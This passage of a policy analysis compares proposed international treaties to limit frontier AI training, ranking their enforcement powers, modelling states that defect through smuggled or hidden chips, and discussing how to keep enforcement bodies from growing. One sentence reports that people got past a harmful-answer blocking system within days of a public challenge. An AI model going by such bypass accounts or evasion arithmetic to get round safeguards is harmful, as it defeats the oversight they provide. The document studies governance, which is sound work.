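The table includes the designs from earlier sections. The fourth column lists the states that must take part for a proposal to achieve its aim, regardless of its formal membership rules.

| Strongest power | Proposal | Who holds the power | States it needs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US Joint Commitment | Nobody | United States | None |
| None | Limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Nobody | None, since companies would agree | Model ability, perhaps measured by perplexity |
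| None yet | Manchester Compact | Undecided | Leading AI states | Humans keep control |
| Reporting | Council of Europe convention | Conference of the parties | Any that ratify | None on training |
| Reporting | Compute-cap treaty of 2023 | Member states, later an agency | Leading AI states | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Inspection | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Network of AI safety institutes | States with leading developers | Audits above a compute threshold, pause if risk is too high |
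| Inspection | Mutual inspection | United States and China | The same two | Whatever they agree |
| Inspection | Martin and Kelly's model | Independent auditors | United States and China | Restraint on frontier AI |
| Supply denial | Chips for Peace | Members | United States and its chip-making allies | Common safety standards |
| Supply denial | Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-exporting members | The main chip suppliers | Regulation of frontier AI |
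| Supply denial | Pause Button | Chip-making states and regulators | The main chip suppliers | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Supply denial | *Keep the Future Human* | Regulators, through the chips | States that make or own many chips | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Supply denial | *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, later international bodies | States with leading developers | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Supply denial or economic penalties | Salib's threat of throttling | United States | United States and China | A mutual slowdown |
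| Economic penalties | Certification of jurisdictions | Members' trade authorities | Several large markets | Licences, for example above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Economic penalties | Middle-power treaty | Members | Many middle powers | Verification like that of Scher and colleagues |
| Forcible disablement | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each great power | None | Bids for dominance through AI |
| Forcible disablement | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Any member | United States, China and chip suppliers | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
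| Central operation | MAGIC | The consortium | All leading AI states | No advanced AI outside the consortium |
| Central operation | Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | A joint laboratory | All leading AI states | No very high-risk AI outside the laboratory |

Kill-switches are hard to rank. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* rank at supply denial because states would accept the switches when they joined the treaty. If the switches were secret, both proposals would move up to forcible disablement. Wagman's "enforceable brakes" have no row of their own because they could be either switches of this kind or sanctions, which would rank higher.

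The ranking does not count powers that governments have only promised to negotiate, because those negotiations may fail. If it did, the 2023 treaty would rank at the inspection level or higher, since its future agency would itself do research on powerful AI.

The proposals at the bottom of the table, which need the strongest powers, are not necessarily the most intrusive. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly might need less invasive monitoring than a cap on training. A proposal that uses a strong power also does not necessarily include all the weaker ones. Scher and colleagues combine force with reporting, inspections, export controls and sanctions, but a great power that relied on sabotage alone would have no inspectors and need no one's permission.

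### What eight proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by the three tasks of enforcement: stopping controlled chips from doing forbidden work, controlling new chips, and finding hidden ones. The next table shows how many kinds of measure each proposal includes. The last four proposals are verification studies that leave the choice of limit to governments.

| Proposal | Training ban | Controlled chips (15 kinds) | New chips (11 kinds) | Hidden chips (8 kinds) |
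|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Pause Button | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | None set | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | None set | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | None set | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | None set | 11 | 6 | 7 |

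The totals are 56 measures for controlled chips, 34 for new ones and 30 for hidden ones. The total for controlled chips is higher partly because Koopmanschap and Barten divide that task into more kinds of measure. The four plans with limits use 28% of the available kinds of measure for finding hidden chips, compared with 66% in the four studies. Without Scher and colleagues, the plans' share falls to 13%, all of it from *A Narrow Path*. Researchers have suggested many ways to look for hidden data centres, but most people who draft limits have not adopted them.

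The plans also do little to limit supply to non-parties. Only Scher and colleagues and the Pause Button would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and only Scher and colleagues would restrict non-parties' access to cloud computing. The United States has already begun to regulate cloud computing rentals for its own reasons, so governments could fill this gap.

These counts are a rough guide, because one good method may be worth more than several poor ones and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the mapping lists no chip location registry for the Pause Button, although Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute registry and checks on chips' locations after sale. It also lists 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban, while the Pause Button paper gives that figure only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows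 what the plan was meant to include, but a government reading the original could understand it differently.

### Strict limits and strong powers

Proposals with stricter limits do not reliably require stronger enforcement powers. The two that ban training at the lowest threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, are near opposite ends of the ranking. The 2023 treaty would enforce the ban with declarations, and Scher and colleagues would enforce it with military strikes if necessary. The Pause Button's limit is a hundred times stricter than those of *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, but all three rank at the level of supply denial. MAGIC and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction involve severe powers but set no fixed training threshold.

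A proposal's strictness also depends on more than its training limit. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (roughly 10,000 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those faster than 10²⁰ (roughly 100,000 H100s). Both caps would prohibit Google's data centre in Nebraska, which Epoch AI puts at 199,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues would let it keep operating under supervision, even though their training limit is a thousand times lower.

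A cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, much longer than any worthwhile training run, so inspectors could enforce the training ban at a single site mostly by checking the site's size. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days, so inspectors would have to check what it was running.

A proposal's rank is more closely related to whom it tries to control. Proposals that bind only consenting states can rely on reporting or inspection alone. Pressuring states outside the agreement requires supply denial or economic penalties, and stopping one that already owns enough chips may require force. Scher and colleagues' proposal requires force mainly because its limit is meant to cover every state, including those that never sign.

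Several proposals lack the powers to achieve their stated goals. The 2023 treaty is the clearest case, because it forbids human-level AI but could not stop a member that failed to declare its chips. The Manchester Compact would have the same problem if governments agreed that humans must keep control but each government judged its own compliance. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* aim to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the mapping shows no export controls in either, so a country that didn't join could keep buying chips unless suppliers refused for other reasons.

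*The Pause Button* provides for refusing to sell chips to such a state, but has no measures for finding chips that are already hidden. This is a serious omission because a secret site with 10,000 H100s could break its ban at 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. The same omission matters less in *Keep the Future Human*, which sets its ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking that ban within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 difficult, though not impossible, to conceal.

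## Which powers can be removed before defection succeeds

Some of the proposals in the ranking lack powers they need, and others may have powers they could drop. One way to tell is to start with a design that has the first five powers, remove one at a time, and check whether a defector succeeds that members would otherwise have stopped. The test leaves out central operation because an international monopoly would replace most of the other powers.

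### Five defectors and two limits

A defector succeeds if it completes a training run above the limit. A state that sells chips succeeds if its customer does.

- A small state with no chips openly invites a foreign firm to train there, for the jobs and taxes. It values success at 10.
- A middle power without nuclear weapons ignores the limit and trains on the 100,000 H100-equivalents it already owns. Its government expects superintelligence to settle its security for good and values success at 1,000.
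- A party cheats in secret. It values success at 10.
- A great power with 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly China's stock, leaves openly. It values success at 1,000.
- A chip-making state resumes sales to outsiders. It values the business at 10.

Economic penalties cost any jurisdiction 30, so they deter an open defector only if it gains less than 30 by defecting. As in the earlier example, members need 17 days to notice a run, agree on a response and shut the site down, so force helps only if the run lasts longer than that.

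Bold marks the cells where removing a power changes the outcome.

| Defector | Limit (FLOP) | All five powers | No reporting | No inspection | No supply denial | No economic penalties | No force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state without chips | 10²⁷ | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Small state without chips | 10²⁴ | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | **Fails** | Holds |
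| Middle power with a stock | 10²⁷ | Holds | Holds | Holds | **Fails** | Holds | **Fails** |
| Middle power with a stock | 10²⁴ | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Party that cheats secretly | 10²⁷ | Holds | Holds | **Fails** | Holds | **Fails** | Holds |
| Party that cheats secretly | 10²⁴ | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Great power that leaves | 10²⁷ | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
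| Great power that leaves | 10²⁴ | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Chip-making state | 10²⁷ | Holds | Holds | Holds | – | Holds | Holds |
| Chip-making state | 10²⁴ | Holds | Holds | Holds | – | **Fails** | Holds |

The height of the limit matters more than any single power. With all five powers, members stop four of the five defectors when the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but only two when it is 10²⁴. The gains, losses and response times are invented, so the grid presents reasoning rather than measured results, although data on chips and smuggling support some cells.

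### Where removing a power changes the outcome

**The small state.** A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 100,000 H100s for 290 days. Either supply denial or economic penalties would be enough to stop it, because the firm would struggle to buy that many chips against an export ban and the host would lose more in trade than it gained from the run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 2,000 H100s for two weeks, so it would finish before a 17-day response. Supply denial can't prevent purchases of that size, since Epoch AI lists several alleged smuggling schemes that each moved between 2,000 and 10,000 chips. Only the threat to its trade then deters the host, so the limit fails without economic penalties. The host could try to hide the firm, but it will then have trouble attracting other customers.

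The **middle power** values success at 1,000, so penalties of 30 do not deter it. Members have to stop its run by force, and they have plenty of time because the run takes 290 days. The run finishes if they lose the power to use force. If they lose only supply denial, the government can keep buying chips until its run takes less than 17 days, which requires about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it valued success at only 10, penalties would deter it and losing either power would make no difference. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take seven hours on its existing chips, which is too short for any response.

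Some middle powers may soon have far more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large data centres announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. At the earlier figure of roughly 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the Emirates' planned 5 gigawatts would power 5 million H100-equivalents. If the state seized all of them, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in six days. Not every announced data centre gets built, but each one that is built makes force less likely to stop a defection in time.

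**The secret cheat.** Without inspections, a party can run the forbidden training in a declared data centre and say that the chips are serving customers, so it does not need a hidden site. Suppose inspections and intelligence together give a 10% chance of discovery each month, and intelligence alone gives 2%. If discovery must come within nine months to be early enough, removing inspections cuts the total chance from 61% to 17%, below the 25% needed for deterrence.

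Without economic penalties, a party caught cheating loses its project but little else. If that loss is only 2, deterrence requires an 83% chance of discovery, so the party would try to cheat and would succeed about four times in ten. Removing force matters less, because a 33% chance of discovery would still deter a party that suffered penalties but kept its project.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, secret cheating succeeds against all five powers. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s finishes the run in 29 days, and the party can then dismantle the site.

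**The chip-making state.** A state that resumes sales alone can't keep supplying its customers once stocks of the parts made elsewhere run out, but those stocks may last long enough for the defection to succeed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google's processors with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about 22,000 a day. At that rate a customer could receive 100,000 in five days, but would then need 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so others could still stop it. Half a day of shipments would let a customer reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and only the seller's fear of penalties prevents that. The column for supply denial is blank because without supply denial there is no ban on sales to break.

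Reporting does not change any outcome by itself. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the relevant sites are so large that members could find most of them without declarations. Declarations would help more at 10²⁴ FLOP, but members still could not stop someone from cheating in secret.

Removing one power at a time also misses cases where two powers can substitute for each other. Against a small state at 10²⁷ FLOP, supply denial and economic penalties each seem unnecessary when removed alone, but if both are removed, members can only use force.

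### How long supply denial alone contains a small state

At the low limit, supply denial fails immediately against any state that can pay a smuggler. At the high limit, it delays defection by some years, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a small state obtains 5,600 H100s, the number involved in one alleged scheme on Epoch AI's list. By the formula that Rahman uses, the longest worthwhile training run at current rates is four and a half months. In that time the chips perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1/38 of what the model requires. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a run of that length becomes sufficient in about 19 months, and the state has its model after roughly two years. MIRI expects the requirement to fall by a factor of about 20 in the coming year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20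 a year, the state would have its model in about 18 months.

Under a strict treaty that slowed progress to 50% a year, a two-year run would be worthwhile. The same chips would then initially fall short by only a factor of seven, and the state would need about seven years in total. Both estimates assume that the state never gets more chips. Sales of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and smuggling would grow just as fast if it stayed a constant share of sales.

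In neither case would the state break the limit. Its run would stay far below 10²⁷ FLOP, and the model would be dangerous anyway.

A small state is unlikely to make its own chips in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a factory able to make leading AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Simpler factories might be enough once less compute is needed, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied. The firm's staff are harder to control. MIRI warns that a few relocated researchers could greatly advance a project, and wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to do banned work. This penalty on individuals already goes beyond supply denial.

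*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If so, supply denial can only delay a small state.

### What could bind a great power

The great power succeeds in every cell of the grid. With 2 million H100-equivalents, it reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, less than the 17 days a response takes, and attacking it would risk nuclear war. The United States could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two days if it held 72% of today's 20 million chips, which is the share of AI compute sold or made since 2022 that ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

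Analysts disagree about how much leverage supply denial still gives over China. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion piece for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear rules are a good model for AI but can't be enforced in the same way. Amir notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the controls still limit how much AI compute China can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

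Both can be right, because supply denial can keep China far behind the United States without necessarily keeping it under an AI limit, which is a fixed amount of compute. If Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 400,000, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 72 days.

The most ambitious plan to use economic pressure comes from *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which sets out the middle-power treaty in the ranking. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would respond to increasingly dangerous research with stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would act together so that no single member bore all the retaliation.

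The plan depends on acting early. A superpower that considers superintelligence a distant prospect may value the project less than its trade, but it will value the project more as success gets closer. By the proposal's own account, even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. The plan's best chance is that one superpower joins to weaken the other, which nearly everyone else would then isolate, but this requires the first superpower's consent.

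Consent is more plausible if the project endangers the state that runs it. Suppose winning is worth *V*, a disaster costs *D*, and the chance of disaster is *q*. A government that ignores its rivals should go ahead only if

*q* < *V* / (*V* + *D*).

This is the formula for deterring a cheat, with the chance of disaster replacing the chance of detection. At *q* = 5%, going ahead is worthwhile unless the disaster is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people who expect defection imagine roughly this gamble. It argues that the real chance of disaster is so high that any leader who understood it would want a treaty, but most leaders do not seem to share this view of the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a weaker claim, using game theory to show that a moratorium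 is not necessarily against a superpower's interest.

Inspection addresses Amir's objection that neither government would slow down if the other might secretly continue. In the grid, removing inspection makes no difference to a great power that has already left, but it could make one that is still participating leave. In the earlier two-state race, a government held back only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same.

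A government that wants to stop can act quickly at home. Amir reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company had to disable for everyone. The company also said that rival systems could reproduce the problem, so stopping one company did not remove the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that the United States could halt its own development first and negotiate while it still leads, which would also show that it takes the risk seriously. If the lead is small, the paper adds, the pause has to include China from the start.

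Outsiders can bind a small state by making its project unprofitable or refusing to supply equipment for it. Nothing in this evidence suggests that they can bind a great power without force or its consent. They can mainly make it easier for a great power to keep a promise, by proving that its rival is keeping the same one.

### How quickly the rules must change

The small state with 5,600 chips obtained a dangerous model without breaking the limit because nobody had lowered it. A body that can change the limit quickly would reduce this problem, but governments could instead start with a lower limit and change it less often. The table shows how many times lower than the dangerous level the initial limit must be to stay safe until the next review. The first rate is the historical average that Scher and colleagues use, and the second is one analyst's best guess, published in an Epoch AI newsletter.

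| Time between reviews | Requirement falls 3× a year | Requirement falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| One year | 3 | 10 |
| Three years | 27 | 1,000 |

The limit also needs a margin for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold. If the dangerous level is 10²⁷ FLOP and falls tenfold a year, a body that reviews its limit annually would have to set it at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that reviews it monthly at about 1.2 × 10²⁶. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in 40 days and the higher one in 11 months. Faster rule-making therefore lets governments set a higher limit, which is much easier to enforce.

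Changing a limit quickly helps only if members already monitor the sites that the new limit would cover. The draft by Scher and colleagues meets this condition as written, because its monitoring covers clusters far too small to break its ban in a reasonable time. If members monitored only the largest data centres, a new threshold could take effect in a day, but finding the smaller sites might take two years.

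Most changes to the threshold do not need anyone's discretion either. The treaty could lower it on a fixed schedule, for example by half every four months, unless members agreed to stop. A body would then need emergency powers only for a sudden advance. Nobody has tried such a schedule for AI, so this argument rests only on arithmetic.

### The smallest group of states

Each result assumes that certain states cooperate.

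| Result | Smallest group | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A small state cannot equip a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | United States, China and South Korea for new chips; states with large stocks for used ones | Data on supply and smuggling |
| A small state refuses to host a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | One or two large markets | Reasoning from the trade example |
| Members stop a middle power at 10²⁷ FLOP | The group that denies it chips, including one great power willing to use force and another that does not protect the target | Reasoning, with some precedents from attacks on nuclear programmes |
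| A party does not cheat secretly at 10²⁷ FLOP | The party, a rival that inspects it and a large market | Assumed chances of discovery |
| A chip-making state does not resume sales | Another supplier it cannot replace and a large market | Data on supply; reasoning about deterrence |
| A great power stays | United States and China, each by choice | Reasoning and theoretical models |

South Korea is in the first group because memory is the step that takes the fewest governments to block. Outside China, only South Korean and American firms supply it, whereas a ban on processors would need the cooperation of Taiwan and every other country with advanced fabrication. The Netherlands matters more for preventing new factories than for stopping production at existing ones.

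Controlling used chips requires the cooperation of more states. Epoch AI's import data put about 10% of AI compute in China, which leaves about 18% outside China and the United States. That would be about 3.6 million of today's chips, and a small state could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days with fewer than 3% of them. MIRI expects most countries with large stocks of chips to join because they depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. It also warns that the cost of monitoring outsiders may discourage smaller countries from joining early, and wants the founding members to pay most of it.

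Taiwan might be unable to sign a treaty in which China is a leading member, but it could still cooperate. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

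## Keeping enforcement powers from growing

Powers strong enough to stop a determined country from training a forbidden model could also help a government dominate its own people or other states. Critics raised this danger in a 2023 debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nora Belrose argued that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could become indefinite, and that governments could probably sustain an indefinite pause only with a global police state.

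The argument that an AI limit might replace one permanent catastrophe with another works only if enforcement requires watching nearly everyone, if the enforcement powers spread to matters other than AI, and if nobody can take them back.

### How many people enforcers would have to watch

Matthew Barnett points out that a ban on AI allows no exceptions anywhere and that training gets cheaper every year. Once an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, enforcers would have to monitor ordinary computers.

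Alexander disputes that chip controls need anything like this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He defends Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The United States regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, and most people hardly notice. Alexander adds that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how well those customers protect the chips.

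Laptops and phones would stay outside the system. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices grew enough to make this possible in secret, governments could tax the devices or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander concedes that companies would lose the freedom to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

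The comparison with medicines holds only while dangerous training needs large clusters. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that these would eventually include consumer computers, which they think governments should not monitor even if they could. If inspectors start with clusters of *N* chips and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, they have to watch single chips after

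years = ln *N* / ln *r*.

For 10,000 H100s, this takes about eight years with a threefold annual fall and four years with a tenfold one. With the 50% annual progress that Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, it takes about 23 years. Restrictions on research can therefore keep enforcement away from ordinary people for much longer, but they require governments to watch researchers. Belrose and Matthew Barnett are probably wrong about the surveillance a limit would need in its first few years, but are more likely to be right about a limit that lasts for decades.

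### Whether the powers would spread

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) uses a dispute between Apple and the FBI to show how a government might repurpose chip monitoring. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into the iPhone of a suspected terrorist. Apple objected in court, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the hearing, so no judge settled whether the government could compel the company to help. An agency with access to monitoring features in AI chips might likewise want to log every chip's use and location in a national database.

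Bernabei and colleagues would let the chips take snapshots of a model or report that a training run had passed a threshold, but not collect the training data. This is a stronger protection than a promise not to misuse data, because an agency cannot search data the chips never collected.

In the 2023 debate, Alexander considered worries about world dictatorship silly, since global treaties usually fail by being too weak. He expected the public to abandon a ban that interfered with their laptops. David Manheim, another participant, observed that no treaty had yet led to global tyranny. But few treaties have had powers like those in the strictest AI proposals, so their record is only modestly reassuring.

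A power can also grow a lot without anyone becoming a dictator. Alexander noted that California had nearly stopped building houses without becoming a police state. Matthew Barnett replied that modern zoning goes back to a 1926 Supreme Court decision, and that people who feared an intrusive expansion of government at the time were right.

The danger may be more likely to come from a national government than from an international body. Plan A combines its ban on new open-weight models with a duty to publish training methods, so that companies in several countries can keep up with the leader. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish, and so gain control over AI even if no international body became more powerful.

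### Two international bodies that grew

The IAEA gained much deeper access to countries after inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Additional Protocol of 1997 expanded the agency's access further, but it applies only to states that accept it. More than 140 have accepted it, while others, including Brazil, still refuse.

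The IAEA kept almost entirely to nuclear matters. When the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991, it created a separate commission for them and left the IAEA with the nuclear work. The agency later asked to visit Parchin, an Iranian military site with no declared nuclear material, but only because it suspected explosives tests connected with a nuclear bomb.

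The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) developed very differently. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It extended its rules to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, terrorist financing in 2001, the financing of weapons of mass destruction from 2008 and cryptocurrencies in 2018. Some governments used the rules on terrorist financing to harass charities and critics, which the FATF later acknowledged and tried to correct. The organisation also began with a limited term, which its members kept renewing until they made it permanent in 2019.

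The difference seems to come from who had to agree. Each state could decide whether to accept the IAEA's new inspections, which slowed their spread and left gaps. The FATF has no treaty, so a few dozen members could rewrite its standards and then press about 200 jurisdictions to follow them under threat of a blacklist. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the attacks of September 2001 would have created pressure for new financial controls under any arrangement. But an AI treaty that a two-member council can amend for everyone would be closer to the FATF than to the IAEA in this respect.

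Neither body became a tyranny, but the FATF's history shows that a body can take on new subjects through steps that each seem reasonable, and that its members may not want it to end.

### Whether anyone could take the powers back

Matthew Barnett cites temporary bans that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. An AI pause could also become permanent. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, which would give governments a reason to keep extending it. Manheim was not convinced that governments would keep a policy that everybody agreed had become irrelevant.

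Some of the strongest supporters of a ban do not want it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) answers "No." It expects that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that someone would get around the ban. It also argues that holding humanity at its present level forever would probably take draconian control of what people think and do. Its preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make future researchers much more intelligent, so that they can build superintelligence safely. This plan gives the ban a purpose and a condition for ending it, but no end date, and the biotechnology might not work.

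Alexander also expects any pause to be temporary. In 2023 he tried extreme limits on computing power in an online forecasting tool, and they delayed its predicted date for transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. That makes a permanent ban unlikely, but inspectors, databases and emergency laws can outlast the rule they were created to enforce. A government that had lost control of AI development might also impose stricter controls before it gave up.

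### Legal limits and what they cost

**A closed list of subjects** would prevent the kind of growth seen at the FATF. An AI treaty could let its agency act only on large training runs and the chips they need. But the agency could not act on a dangerous method outside the list until states amended the treaty. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. If its parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them can tighten the controls on a chemical already on its list, and the change binds everyone. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a committee lower its compute threshold quickly but require ratification before inspectors could examine anything other than training.

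With **enforcement left to states**, the international body has no police of its own, so it cannot easily turn against its members. But enforcement becomes less reliable, because national agencies may protect their own companies. State enforcement also does not protect people from their own governments. A dissident may have more to fear from a national agency that keeps information for years than from a foreign inspector who sees the same information and leaves after a week.

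Vetoes do the least damage when they apply to new powers. A veto over every use of an existing power does much more damage, because the states with the most chips will use it to exempt themselves from inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this because no single state can block a challenge inspection.

**Judicial review** lets a court cancel decisions that exceed the body's powers or rest on bad evidence, but courts are slow. The UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 on suspicion of financing terrorism. The European Union's highest court did not rule until 2008 that the EU had violated his rights by enforcing the freeze without letting him contest the evidence, and he stayed on the UN list until 2012. If an AI agency had to wait even a month for a judge, a shorter training run could finish before the agency acted.

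An enforcement body could instead act first and face review afterwards. Inspectors might, for example, be able to switch off suspicious chips for 30 days, after which the order would lapse unless a court or council confirmed it. If the suspicion was wrong, the owner could regain use of the chips and claim compensation. This works for reversible measures, but a court that reviewed the bombing of a data centre could only award damages.

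**Separating inspection from punishment** gives inspectors less reason to shape their findings to suit a penalty, and it prevents either body from coercing a state alone. It also delays the response. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December. Such a delay is tolerable if a violation takes years to produce a dangerous result, as it often does with nuclear weapons. AI violations may become dangerous sooner, so the two bodies would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a given finding.

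Expiry dates and withdrawal rights constrain an enforcement body more firmly than other safeguards because they can remove all its powers at once, but they also weaken the AI limits the most.

### How an agreement could end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how nine arms control and environmental treaties end. None includes criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mainly set out how a state may leave if the treaty has not achieved its purpose.

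Finke assumes an agreement that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps as certain conditions are met. A good condition should accurately track whether AI has become safe to develop, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. It should also leave states enough sovereignty that they are not tempted to cheat, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke prioritizes these qualities in that order and rates possible conditions as follows.

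| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
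| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke describes a system for blocking harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got past it on all ten test questions, but several people did so within five days when its developers opened a public challenge. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

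Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke models the agreement on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research, but would apply the restrictions from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

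Five years may be too short. Bernabei and colleagues point out that governments took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another year to bring it into force. A similar delay would leave the new organisation one year to solve a problem that has no agreed solution. Somebody would also have to keep lowering the limit, by a factor of 243 over the five years if compute requirements fell threefold a year.

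The deadline favors states that want to resume development, because a large state could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite bias, since either of the two leading powers can keep the halt in force indefinitely. A treaty could reduce both problems by raising the cap by a set amount if renewal fails, instead of removing it.

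Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He considers a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. He wants members to be free to resume development before that state catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one leading facility took only about four, so Finke bases the notice period on the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a 2010 study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would prefer no withdrawal clause.

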